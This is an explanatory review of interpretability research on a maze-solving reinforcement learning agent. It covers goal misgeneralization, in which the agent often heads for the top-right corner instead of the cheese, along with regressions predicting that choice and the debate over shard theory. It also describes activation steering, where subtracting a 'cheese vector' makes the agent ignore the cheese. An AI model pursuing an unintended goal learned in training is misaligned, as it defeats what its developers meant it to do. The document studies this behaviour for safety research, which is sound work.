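# Steering maze-solving reinforcement learning agents by editing their activations

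## The maze agent, its training and the tools used to study it

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that they could redirect a trained maze-running agent, without further training, by altering the numbers its neural network computes between receiving an image and choosing an action. Subtracting one fixed set of values from these numbers made the agent mostly ignore the cheese it had learned to reach, and raising a single number out of 32,768 often drew it to a part of the maze the researchers chose.

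The agent is a cartoon mouse in a simple video game. Mini and colleagues took it from Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), who had trained it for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. It suited the later project for that reason, and also because the network is too large for anyone to understand just by reading its weights, and a mouse walking through a maze is easy to watch. Alex Turner, who proposed and supervised the project, collected the group's four less formal posts about it in *Interpreting a Maze-Solving Network*, under the name TurnTrout (2023).

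### Reinforcement learning and the policy network

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions that lead to reward become more probable. The maze agent uses a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions of adjustable constants called weights. The network takes an image of the maze as input and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities.

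The agent's policy is the rule that turns an image into action probabilities, and a policy network computes this rule. A forward pass is one run of the network from image to probabilities, and each number the network computes along the way is an activation. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the image.

The agent receives reward only during training, and the trained network contains no written statement of its goal. Researchers therefore have to infer the goal from the agent's behaviour or activations.

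### The Procgen maze

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of sixteen small games whose levels a program generates from a number called the seed. The same seed always gives the same level. In the maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and has to find one piece of cheese. The mazes range from 3×3 to 25×25 squares, and walls fill the rest of the 25×25 game grid around the smaller ones.

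The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with walls between all neighbouring cells, goes through the walls in random order, and removes a wall only if the cells on either side are not yet connected. It stops once every cell connects to every other. The resulting maze has no loops and no islands, so exactly one shortest path joins any two squares, a property that much of the later analysis relies on.

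At each step the network receives a 64×64 colour image of the entire maze, or 12,288 numbers. Each maze square is only about two and a half pixels wide, so the image looks blurry to a person, but it contains all the information about the maze. The best next move therefore depends only on the current image, and an agent without memory can in principle play perfectly. *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (2022), which uses the same game, also notes that the image is complete and gives the time limit as 500 steps.

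All Procgen games share one list of fifteen actions, many of which do the same thing in a maze. Three of the network's outputs move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down and seven leave it where it is. Adding the probabilities of equivalent actions gives one probability each for left, right, up, down and no-op.

### Fifteen networks with different cheese regions

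Langosco and colleagues changed where the cheese appears and trained fifteen maze networks, numbered 1 to 15. In the training levels of network *n*, the cheese lay on a random free square within the top-right *n*×*n* squares. It was therefore always in the corner for network 1, while for network 15 it could be on any free square in a region covering more than a third of the grid. Most of the later work concerns network 5.

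Each network trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the episode. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents overfit small sets of Procgen levels, and that it could take as many as 10,000 training levels before agents performed as well on unseen levels as on those they trained on. The maze agents trained on ten times that number, so memorized routes are unlikely to explain their behavior.

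The agent was trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard method that trains two outputs together, a policy (the "actor") and a "critic" that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect from its current position. PPO makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the critic estimated and less likely when it turns out worse. It also limits how much each round of updates can change the policy. Each step of delay multiplied the reward by 0.999, so cheese 100 steps away was worth about 9.05 instead of 10. This discount mildly favors shorter paths to the cheese, regardless of the straight-line distance across the walls.

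When Ulisse Mini trained a new network with the 5×5 recipe, its average reward rose quickly to almost 10 and stayed there. Too little training therefore does not explain how such an agent behaves in other mazes.

### From image to action

The network follows IMPALA, a design for processing game images that Procgen researchers use by default. It has about 3.5 million weights and fifteen convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input and computes how strongly each patch matches each filter. The results for one filter form a grid of numbers called a channel.

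The image passes through three IMPALA blocks in turn. Each IMPALA block starts with a convolution, followed by a pooling step that keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's height and width. Two residual blocks follow. Each residual block sets negative numbers to zero, applies a convolution, repeats both steps, and adds the result to its input. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutions, and the network has fifteen.

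After the third block, the network flattens its grids into one list and feeds it to a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input. Two further dense layers produce the action probabilities and the critic's estimate. The original IMPALA design also included a recurrent component, which carries information from one step to the next. Langosco and colleagues left it out and gave the network one frame at a time, so the agent has no memory. Its action probabilities are therefore the same whenever the mouse stands on the same square of the same maze.

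Most of the editing experiments changed activations at the output of the first residual block in the second IMPALA block, about halfway through the network. We call this the middle layer. Two earlier pooling steps shrink the grid from 64×64 to 16×16. With 128 channels, the layer has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations.

Each position in one of these channels corresponds to a region of the maze, because a convolution applies the same filter everywhere and combines only neighbouring values. If the cheese moves left in the image, a channel that responds to cheese shows the same response further left. A channel is 16 positions wide and the game grid is 25 squares wide, so column 12 of a channel corresponds to roughly column 19 of the grid. The match is approximate because one activation spans about one and a half maze squares.

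Information also spreads slowly through convolutional layers. Cheese in a corner of the image can influence only 25 of the 256 positions in a middle-layer channel, and cheese in the centre about 100. At this depth the network has combined little information from distant parts of the maze, and the dense layers that combine information from all positions come only at the end. It is therefore reasonable to expect the middle layer to hold something more like a map of the maze than a chosen move.

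An activation edit changes some of the network's activations during a forward pass. If *f* is the part of the network up to the middle layer and *g* is the rest, an ordinary forward pass on an image *x* computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). The edit changes *f*(*x*), and *g* then runs as usual. Researchers can add a fixed vector *v*, which gives *g*(*f*(*x*) + *v*), overwrite a single activation, or swap in channels from a forward pass on another maze. The weights do not change, so removing the edit restores the original agent exactly.

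Edits of this kind test whether an activation affects behavior. An activation may vary with the position of the cheese even if the later layers don't use it, but if changing the activation changes where the mouse goes, they do use it. The edits might not have produced interpretable behavior, because the later layers never received edited inputs during training. Mini and colleagues write that they were surprised the agent still behaved coherently.

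### Goal misgeneralization

The cheese was restricted to one region during training to make the agent's goal ambiguous. When the cheese is always in the corner, going to the cheese and going to the corner earn the same reward, so training does not distinguish between them. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such mazes and then placed the cheese at random. The agent ignored the cheese and navigated skillfully through unfamiliar mazes to the upper-right corner.

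They called this goal misgeneralization, meaning that outside its training conditions the agent keeps its capabilities but pursues a goal other than the intended one. An agent that bumped into walls in new mazes would instead show a failure of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* also distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the stated goal is a poor proxy for what the developers want. The maze reward was not a poor proxy, because the agent received it only for reaching the cheese.

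Langosco and colleagues gave a formal version too. Take the route τ that a policy follows in the new environment and compare two explanations of it. One treats the policy as an agent pursuing some reward function *R*, and averages the probability of the route over many candidate rewards:

*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) = Σ<sub>*R*</sub> *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where η(*R*) is the prior weight on each candidate. The other treats the policy as a mere "device", an arbitrary rule from observations to moves, and averages over such rules to get *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). Goal misgeneralization means that the intended reward is low and yet *p*<sub>agt</sub> is on average larger than *p*<sub>dev</sub>. In a small grid world the test sorted cases correctly. For routes to the goal's old location the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation (lower means a better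 fit), while for random wandering the figures were 72 and 69.

The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and the claim about the Procgen maze is based on observations of the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues acknowledged that "go to the upper right" is a plausible description of the learned goal, but that another description might fit the same behaviour.

The researchers expected the problem to fade as the cheese region grew, and it did, but more slowly than they had thought. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. Network 5 was trained with a region in the middle of this range. Going to the extreme corner and stopping there would often have missed the cheese in training, so the network had to learn something about cheese itself. In new mazes, it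 sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes goes to the corner instead.

Later experiments tested how many training levels must move the goal from its usual location to keep an agent from learning to seek that location instead. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Mazes can require more. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese-in-the-corner task and found that standard training kept producing corner-seekers until about 10% of levels placed the cheese elsewhere. Methods that favour training levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score needed only 1% or less.

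Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the resulting goals follow any pattern. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes, some on one target and some on two in succession, and then tested them on pairs of objects they had never had to choose between in training. Using a single score per object for each agent, they could predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. A preference for the first target's features also persisted after training on the second. At least in mazes, unintended goals are fairly consistent, so it is sensible to look for them inside a network.

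### Decision squares and vector fields

Because a maze has no loops, the routes from the start to the cheese and to the top-right corner share a path at first and never rejoin after they split. The square where they split is the decision square. Some mazes have no decision square because the cheese is on the route to the corner, so the agent never has to choose between them.

Decision squares give a cleaner measurement than whole runs. A run involves dozens of random draws, so the mouse may reach or miss the cheese by chance. At the decision square, a researcher can read off the probability of the one step towards the cheese and compare it before and after an edit.

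To see the policy across a whole maze, Mini and colleagues drew vector fields. They placed the mouse on each free square in turn, ran a forward pass, and drew an arrow with components

*x* = *p*(right) − *p*(left), *y* = *p*(up) − *p*(down).

Suppose the probabilities at some square are 0.7 for right, 0.1 for left, 0.03 for up, 0.07 for down and 0.1 for no-op. Then *x* = 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 and *y* = 0.03 − 0.07 = −0.04. The arrow (0.6, −0.04) points almost straight right and very slightly down. Its length of about 0.6 shows a strong but not certain tendency to move that way. Since the agent has no memory, the arrows describe its behaviour on each square no matter how it got there.

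Reducing five probabilities to two numbers loses information. An arrow of zero length could mean that the mouse is certain to stay put, or that it is equally likely to go left and right. This rarely matters for following the general direction of the policy, and the pictures showed that some early guesses were wrong. In certain mazes the arrows lead to neither the cheese nor the corner, and the mouse settles elsewhere along the right-hand side. Subtracting the original field from the field under an edit gives a third picture, with arrows only on the squares where the edit changed the mouse's tendencies.

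## What decides whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner

Mini and colleagues tested whether the layout of a maze predicts if network 5 will reach the cheese. They ran the agent once in each of 10,000 mazes generated from random seeds, then discarded mazes without a decision square and mazes with the cheese in its training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of the remaining 5,239 runs, so a useful prediction method has to be more accurate than always guessing "reaches cheese", which is right 71.4% of the time.

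### Predicting the outcome from distances

After watching many runs, the team suspected that closeness mattered, but they didn't know which distances mattered or how to measure them. They measured the distance between five pairs of landmarks, such as the cheese and the decision square, both in a straight line and in steps along the maze's paths. This gave ten features, and the eleventh was the cheese's distance from the bottom-left of the game grid.

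They fed these features to a logistic regression, which models the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*<sub>0</sub> + *b*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub> + …

Here *p* is the probability that the agent reaches the cheese, each *x* is a feature of the maze, and fitting the model sets the coefficients *b*. A negative coefficient on a distance means the agent is less likely to reach the cheese as that distance grows. The fitting method penalizes large coefficients, which pushes the coefficients of unhelpful features towards zero. To measure accuracy, the team held back 20% of the runs and used the fitted model to predict their outcomes.

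Six of the eleven features, each used alone, predicted better than the constant guess, which was 71.4% accurate. All six were distances from the cheese to something else and had negative coefficients. The four distances between the decision square and the top-right did no better than the constant guess.

A model using three features together was 82.4% accurate and made a little over a third fewer errors than always guessing the same outcome. No model of this kind could reach 100%, because the agent draws its moves at random.

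| Feature | Accuracy alone | Coefficient with all three | Accuracy of the other two without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance, cheese to top-right square | 77.3% | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps, decision square to cheese | 75.4% | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight-line distance, decision square to cheese | 76.1% | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most. In one pair of mazes, it outweighs the other two features, the number of steps and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. In the first maze, the cheese is near the corner but four steps from the decision square (about 2.8 squares in a straight line), and the agent makes the detour. In the second, the cheese is further from the corner but only two steps from the decision square (2 squares in a straight line), and the agent passes it by.

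Monte M, another member of the team, plotted how often the agent found the cheese against the cheese's horizontal and vertical offset from the corner. The agent always found the cheese when it was in the training region and found it less often as the offset grew, though the decline was not linear. Monte M noted that such a plot is not direct evidence of a cause. Position can matter even in a convolutional network because the dense layers at the end can treat each position differently.

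It makes sense that the number of steps to the cheese matters, since the training reward shrank slightly with every step of delay. It is more surprising that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese also matters, because the agent sees the entire maze in every image and, with walls in the way, that distance doesn't determine how long the trip takes. An agent that only weighed the value of the cheese against the time to reach it would treat two pieces of cheese ten steps away alike, even if one lay just behind a wall and the other across the maze. Mini and colleagues infer that seeing cheese nearby in the image helps trigger the agent's pursuit of it.

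### Are the three distances real influences?

The distances are correlated, which makes their coefficients hard to interpret. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far from it in a straight line (the correlation between the two measures is 0.886). When two features carry almost the same information, weight can shift from one to the other with little effect on the regression's predictions, and even the sign of a coefficient may be meaningless. This problem, called multicollinearity, is measured with the variance inflation factor, which is how many times larger a coefficient's variance becomes because its feature is correlated with the others. A value above 4 is a common warning sign. In the six-feature model, two features had factors of about 108, because the distance from the cheese to the corner square is nearly the same as its distance to the 5×5 region. The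 factors for the final three features were 1.05, 4.64 and 4.66.

A reader raised this problem after the team's first post, which reported four predictors. The fourth was the straight-line distance from the decision square to the 5×5 region. Its coefficient was +1.326, so the agent seemed more likely to reach the cheese when the decision square was farther from the corner. The team admitted that it could not explain this.

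In response, the team checked which signs were stable by refitting the six-feature model on 2,000 random splits of the data. Only the three features in the table never changed sign. Mini and colleagues report that these three also kept their signs across 200 random subsets of the features, although the team's earlier account mentions a few flips for the distance from cheese to corner. The paper also prints one coefficient of the third feature as +0.523, where the earlier account has −0.523. The plus is probably a misprint, since it would itself be a flip. The odd fourth predictor was not predictive on its own and became predictive only with its sign reversed, so the team judged it a statistical artefact.

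The change of sign does not prove that the effect of the distance from the cheese to the corner is an artefact, because a real effect can stay hidden until the model holds other features fixed. Another reader had suggested that the further the agent has to walk to the corner, the less likely it is to get there, and the more often it ends up with the cheese. One of the team's regressions fits this. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the corner raised accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, with a positive coefficient. The mazes have no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always runs through the decision square. If the steps from the decision square to the cheese stay fixed, a longer path from the cheese to the corner means a longer path from the decision square to the corner.

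The evidence is strongest for the number of steps to the cheese, because the team also tested it by editing mazes by hand. When they lengthened the path to the cheese but kept the straight-line distances the same, the agent became much less likely to take the first step towards it. The result can't be due to a longer path giving the agent more chances to stray, because the team measured only that first step.

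The evidence is weaker for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. Dropping this distance lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the main data and did not lower it in a second batch of 10,000 runs. Mazes that vary only this distance are hard to build, and the few that the team tried gave mixed results. Mini and colleagues treat the distance as an established influence in their main text but are more cautious in the appendix.

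### Other networks, and mazes where the agent reaches neither target

The team ran the same three-feature regression on networks 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes for each. It left out networks 1 and 2 because they did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares. In all thirteen networks, the agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was more steps from the decision square or further from the corner. Even network 15, which trained with cheese across a much larger region, had a coefficient of −1.726 on the distance from the cheese to the corner.

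The straight-line distance to the cheese again did worse. Its coefficient was negative in nine networks, zero in three and positive in one. Its influence also looks strongest in network 5, the one the team studied most closely, where the coefficient was −0.745. With so few mazes per network, these differences could partly be noise.

The regressions predict only whether the agent reaches the cheese, but in some mazes, such as the one with seed 0, it heads for neither the cheese nor the corner. The team had expected to find one goal for the cheese and one for the corner, and at first dismissed such mazes as exceptions. They later called this a mistake and concluded that the agent's goals were richer than those two. "Corner-seeking" is therefore only a rough description of what the agent does when it ignores the cheese.

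### The shard theory reading

Turner proposed the project partly to make shard theory more precise. He and Quintin Pope had developed the theory as an account of human values. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was then a postdoc, describes values as "shards", which are influences on decisions that form through reinforcement and become active in particular contexts. For example, when someone enjoys seeing a friend smile, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Similar situations later bring up similar thoughts.

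When training rewarded a move towards cheese, the cheese was usually close to the mouse and always close to the corner. If training strengthened cheese-seeking under those conditions, the theory predicts that cheese will attract the mouse gradually less as its distance from either the mouse or the corner increases. The regressions roughly match this prediction. On this reading, the network contains several goals, and the layout of the maze determines how strongly each one influences the next move.

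Mini and colleagues argue that the agent's goals depend on context, on the evidence that the maze's layout predicts its behaviour. Predictability alone doesn't show this, because an agent with fixed preferences would also respond to the layout. It might value the cheese and the corner at constant amounts, discount both for delay, and choose whichever is then worth more. The fact that straight-line distances help predict the agent's behaviour counts against this simple version, because delay depends only on the number of steps.

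A more elaborate single utility function might still explain the agent's behaviour. The team suggested one in which the agent gains value on every turn from being near the corner, gains a constant amount from the cheese, discounts the future, and does not know that the cheese ends the episode. Such an agent would prefer cheese near the corner because fetching it would take little time away from the corner. The team doubted that this function would predict behaviour well, but did not test it. Under this function, the agent would also have no reason to care about the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. That distance is the least secure of the three predictors, and the choice between the two readings depends partly on it.

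The team also suspected that the agent's priorities shift as it moves through a single maze, which would be hard to reconcile with any fixed utility function. Statistics from decision squares cannot show this because they cover only one position per maze. Vector fields cover every position, but the team did not use them to test the idea systematically. The regressions also do not show how the network combines the influences, although later work found channels near the output that signal a direction and may be part of the mechanism.

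In September 2024 another researcher reported tests of the agent in 15×15 mazes with no inner walls. Without cheese, the agent clearly headed for the top-right only when it was near the edges, and its moves in the middle looked arbitrary. Adding cheese changed the agent's moves near it and had little effect further away. The cheese also changed activations in the network's later layers. This change was large when the agent stood next to the cheese and had mostly faded about four squares away along the diagonal.

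Simple classifiers trained on the activations could still detect cheese almost perfectly in most layers, wherever the mouse stood. The network therefore represents distant cheese even when that cheese barely affects the agent's behaviour, which supports the idea that closeness controls how much the cheese matters. The test can't show whether closeness in steps or in a straight line is responsible, because without walls, cheese that is few steps away is also close in a straight line. Wall-free mazes are also very unlike anything in the agent's training.

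### What people predicted beforehand

In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, Turner invited readers to forecast the team's results before they were published. Before the results, Turner predicted that the agent would tend to go to the top-right 5×5 region and search for cheese more strongly once there, because training had reinforced cheese-seeking most in that region. This was broadly right, though Turner did not mention mazes like seed 0, where the agent goes to neither target.

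Readers who answered the questionnaire disagreed about the agent's goals. Three of them gave probabilities of 60%, 20% and 15% that it had several goals activated by context. The reader who gave 15% assigned 80% to a single objective that the network plans towards. Another assigned 99% to something stranger than either of these possibilities.

Readers' forecasts were more accurate about behaviour. One reader gave a 90% chance that the agent would be more likely to get the cheese when it was closer to the corner in a straight line. The same reader gave about a 70% chance that each of the two distances from the decision square to the cheese would matter, and 40% or less for the distances from the decision square to the corner. The single-feature regressions ranked these distances in much the same order. Another reader, who had already talked to the team, expected the agent to head for the top-right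 and turn aside only for cheese within about five squares. Forecasts like these make the behavioural results weaker evidence for shard theory in particular, since a general sense of how such networks learn may have been enough to predict them.

TurnTrout promised to publish the team's own answers in a retrospective, but it is not among the four posts TurnTrout later collected, so readers cannot compare their own forecasts with the team's full set.

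### The dispute over selection for reward

Turner also used the results to argue against the common view that training selects the policy that earns the most reward, and that inductive biases, such as a tendency to find simple solutions first, only break ties between equally rewarded policies. Turner argued that such a process should have produced an agent that always goes to the cheese, since going to the top-right region does not by itself maximize reward even in training. But network 5 fails to reach the cheese in more than a quarter of the test mazes. Turner concluded that it had learned several goals, some of which would not maximize reward if the agent pursued them alone.

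Turner made a related argument about reward functions. If training could instil any goal that agrees with the true reward on the training mazes, that goal could favour any behaviour in other mazes, even going to the bottom-left square. Most such goals would lead to neither cheese-seeking nor corner-seeking, so the agent's actual behaviour would be very unlikely under this hypothesis.

One reader doubted that anyone holds the tie-breaking view. If it were true, training would nearly always produce a network that memorized its data, and the reader had never seen anyone predict that. Inductive biases clearly do more than break ties. The same reply weakens the argument about reward functions, which relies on every compatible goal being equally likely. Someone who expects training to favour simple goals would already consider "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" far more likely than a preference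 for the bottom-left.

The goals that Turner describes also differ from the policy that training produced. Going to the top-right and then to any cheese nearby earns almost the full reward on the training mazes, so selection for reward could have produced this policy as easily as one that seeks cheese everywhere. The results are still evidence against describing the network as having a single simple goal, whether the cheese or the corner.

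Some critics accepted the results but questioned how much shard theory had contributed. One argued that policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, would be expected to produce this behaviour, and that the useful part of shard theory is mostly an explanation of such methods for safety researchers, who needed one. Another objected that Turner had not defined words like "motivation", so it was unclear which observations would contradict the theory, or even whether a shard could be a small agent with its own utility function. Turner agreed that the theory needed more precision, but replied that readers could still check the forecast about where the agent would go.

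## Subtracting the cheese vector to make the agent ignore the cheese

The regressions describe when the agent ignores the cheese, and Turner wanted to make it do so on demand. Inspired by other researchers' work on a "truth vector", the team recorded the network's activations with cheese in the maze and again without it, then subtracted the difference during later forward passes. This was the first edit they tried, on the first network they loaded, and the agent mostly stopped going to the cheese.

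Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues had already blinded an agent to objects in the Procgen game CoinRun (*Understanding RL Vision*, 2020), but they used optimization to find their edits. Computing the cheese vector takes only two forward passes and a subtraction.

### Computing and applying the vector

The method starts from two images of the same maze, both with the mouse on its starting square. One image contains the cheese and the other doesn't. Write *A*(*m*, *c*, *a*) for the 32,768 middle-layer activations when the walls have layout *m*, the cheese is at *c* and the mouse is at *a*. With *s* for the starting square and ∅ for "no cheese", the cheese vector is

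*v* = *A*(*m*, *c*, *s*) − *A*(*m*, ∅, *s*).

In every later forward pass, Mini and colleagues replace the middle-layer activations with

*A*′(*m*, *c*, *a*) = *A*(*m*, *c*, *a*) + α*v*,

and let the rest of the network run as usual. The coefficient α sets the direction and strength of the edit, so α = −1 subtracts the vector once and α = +1 adds it once. Since *v* stays the same at every step, the edit amounts to giving the layer an extra constant term. The team tried tuning α, but plain addition and subtraction worked best.

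Turner illustrated the arithmetic with an imaginary layer that has only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with the cheese present and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector is (1, 3) − (0, 2) = (1, 1). Suppose the mouse later reaches the top-right corner, with the cheese still in the image, and the layer's activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the cheese vector gives (0, 0) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1), which the later layers use instead of (0, 0).

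Turner chose the layer by subtracting the vector at every available layer and keeping the one where the results looked interesting. This makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is, but probably not by enough to explain the size of the effect the team later measured.

The method also needs two different images. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) built difference vectors from runs that took different routes through a small grid world. These vectors failed to steer the agent because the activations at the fork are identical whichever route the agent then takes.

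### Why the edit is not the same as removing the cheese

On the starting square, subtracting the cheese vector gives exactly the activations without cheese, because the vector is by definition the difference that the cheese makes there. In the two-number example, (1, 3) − (1, 1) = (0, 2). But the team computed the vector only once, with the mouse at the start, and subtracted it wherever the mouse went. On other squares, the subtraction may not give the activations without cheese.

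A little algebra shows when it holds. Let

*D*(*a*) = *A*(*m*, *c*, *a*) − *A*(*m*, ∅, *a*)

be the contribution of the cheese when the mouse is at *a*. The cheese vector is *D*(*s*). With α = −1, the edited activations therefore differ from those of a cheese-free maze by *D*(*a*) − *D*(*s*). The edit removes the cheese exactly if the cheese contributes the same thing now as it did when the mouse stood at the start.

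There is more reason to expect this cancellation here than in many other networks, because the convolutions let the cheese influence only nearby activations. Each middle-layer activation depends on a window of the image about ten positions wide, which is roughly fifteen maze squares. If no window contains both the mouse and the cheese, moving the mouse cannot change the cheese's contribution. So the cancellation is exact when both the starting square and the mouse's current square are far enough from the cheese. If either square is closer, the cancellation is approximate, and we can't determine its accuracy from the algebra alone.

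The 2024 tests in wall-free mazes from *Exploring shard like behavior* offer some evidence that a vector computed at the start is a fairly good match for the rest of the maze. In the later layers, the cheese's effect faded as the mouse moved away from it, but in the earlier layers the size of the effect barely changed. The size began to depend on distance in the first residual block of the third IMPALA block, shortly after the layer where Turner's team subtracted the vector. If the team had subtracted it at a later layer, the vector would probably have matched the rest of the maze less well.

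This evidence is indirect, since two differences can have the same size but point in different directions. The middle layer also contains some joint information about the mouse and the cheese. A regression on 10,000 of its activations predicted the straight-line distance between them with an *R*² of 0.98, which would be hard if the cheese's contribution were completely independent of the mouse's position.

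### The effect across a hundred mazes

The team tested the edit in the mazes with seeds 0 to 99, measuring the probability that the policy steps towards the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of other actions, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The edit noticeably raised the probability of going to the cheese in only one maze, seed 16, where it rose by 0.005.

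The unchanged probability of other moves matters as much as the drop in the probability of moving toward the cheese. An edit that simply damaged the network would also make the mouse miss the cheese, but it would spread the lost probability over useless moves. With the cheese vector subtracted, the mouse still finds its way through the maze and takes the other path at the fork.

As a further check against damage, the team added random numbers of about the same size as the entries of the cheese vector. The vector field broke up into short, scattered arrows and the agent no longer moved coherently, so the network can't work normally after every change of this size. The comparison is slightly unfair, though. Cheese can influence only part of each channel, so the cheese vector is zero everywhere else, whereas noise across the whole layer would also corrupt what the network has computed about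 distant walls. Noise confined to the area around the cheese would have been a stricter comparison.

A cheese vector from a different maze is a better control because it has the structure of a real one. Subtracting the vector from seed 0 in seed 3 did not change the mouse's behavior. So the vector has to fit the maze in some way, and subtracting just any cheese vector at this layer is not enough to affect cheese-seeking.

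Adding the vector with α = +1 barely changed the probabilities at the decision square, even though the probability of stepping toward the cheese had room to rise, starting at or below 0.81 in half the mazes. This fits badly with the team's first guess, that they had isolated a general motivation to seek cheese, which they could turn down by subtracting the vector and turn up by adding it. The failure in seed 3 also fits badly with that guess, because a general desire for cheese should not depend on which maze the vector came from.

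### The local-blinding hypothesis

Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, suggested another explanation, that the vector might affect the network's ability to detect cheese at one particular place in the image. Subtracting it would in effect signal to the later layers that no cheese is there, and adding it would signal that cheese is definitely there. The second signal would be redundant if the network already detects the cheese well.

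Grietzer's idea would explain both awkward results. Adding the vector does little because the network already detects the cheese, and the vector from seed 0 fails in seed 3 because it blocks cheese detection in the wrong place. But the idea came after those results, so they can't count as successful predictions. Testing it required new experiments, and the team ran two kinds.

**Transfer between mazes.** If the vector encodes a location, it should work in any maze with cheese at that location, whatever the walls look like. The mazes with seeds 0 and 795 have different layouts and wall colours, but their cheese is in the same position in the image. Subtracting seed 0's vector in seed 795 made the agent ignore the cheese. A vector also often worked when the cheese in the new maze was up to two squares away, horizontally and vertically, from its original position. Some tolerance is expected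 because one activation in this layer covers about one and a half maze squares and each convolution spreads the signal to its neighbours.

The success in seed 795 is more informative than the failure in seed 3, which may have been related to that maze's small size. The success shows that the vector can work in a maze with a different wall layout, and Mini and colleagues conclude that the vector depends on where the cheese is and not on features such as the placement of walls. They describe the two-square limit as a qualitative finding and give no success rate for it.

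If subtracting the cheese vector only hides the cheese from the agent, the edited agent should behave like an unedited agent in the same maze with the cheese removed. To test this, the team plotted both agents' vector fields and subtracted one from the other. The two agents behaved almost identically on practically every square in seeds 0 and 12, but not in seed 7. The team found a few mazes like seed 7, and judged that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does.

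Mismatches like the one in seed 7 don't necessarily require a second mechanism. Even a vector that encoded only the sight of the cheese would cancel imperfectly wherever *D*(*a*) differs from *D*(*s*), which can happen whenever the mouse and the cheese are close enough to share a window. The blinding explanation would then be correct, and the remaining differences would come from having computed the vector at the start. Recomputing the vector for a few squares near the cheese could test this, although recomputing it at every square would guarantee a perfect match and so provide no evidence. It would be more useful to measure the average gap between the edited and cheese-free policies over all hundred mazes, because the current evidence for equivalence consists of pictures of individual mazes.

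A reader of the team's first post agreed with the blinding explanation. The reader argued that subtracting the vector from the input image, instead of from a later layer, would just erase the cheese's pixels, and the agent would behave exactly as if there were no cheese. The subtraction should also work in later layers as long as the network is mainly decoding the picture, and should stop working roughly where the agent starts to plan its moves. The reader therefore expected the edit to work almost anywhere.

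Replying to a different question, Turner recalled that the chosen layer was the only one that gave good results, but said this had not been rechecked recently. If that's right, it is a problem for the simple version of the hypothesis. Subtraction must work at the input, and an activation in an early layer depends on a smaller window, so the mouse and cheese should interfere less there than in the middle layer. Either Turner's recollection is wrong, or the early layers respond to the edit in a way that blinding doesn't explain. Measuring the drop at the decision square separately for each layer would be easy and would probably test the hypothesis better than more examples from the middle layer.

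Blinding makes it less surprising that the edited agent still behaves coherently. An arbitrary vector can wreck the network's computations, as the random control shows. But if subtracting the cheese vector leaves activations close to those for bare floor, the next layers receive input that was very common in training. Nearly every patch of every training maze had no cheese, even though the agent never trained on a maze without any.

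The edit has limited practical use because computing the vector requires a copy of the maze with the cheese removed, or another maze with its cheese in nearly the same place. Someone who has the cheese-free copy could show that to the agent instead. The edit is therefore mainly useful as evidence that, by the middle layer, the network represents cheese at a given spot in a form that can be subtracted without disturbing much else. It does not show whether hiding the cheese from an agent changes the agent's goal. The edit can be combined with others, and the researchers later applied it together with a second vector that draws the agent to the corner.

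### Repeating the edit on the other networks

All of these results come from network 5. After the first post about it, Turner checked whether the method also worked on the other fourteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. Turner had avoided looking at results from these networks in order to make an honest forecast, and recorded an 80% probability that the technique would "visibly, obviously work" on at least seven of them. The technique would count as working if subtracting the vector substantially reduced the number of arrows pointing towards the cheese in mazes where the agent normally goes to it.

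The forecast was too cautious. Turner could rerun the same code on almost any of the other networks, and nearly all the commentary written for network 5 still applied.

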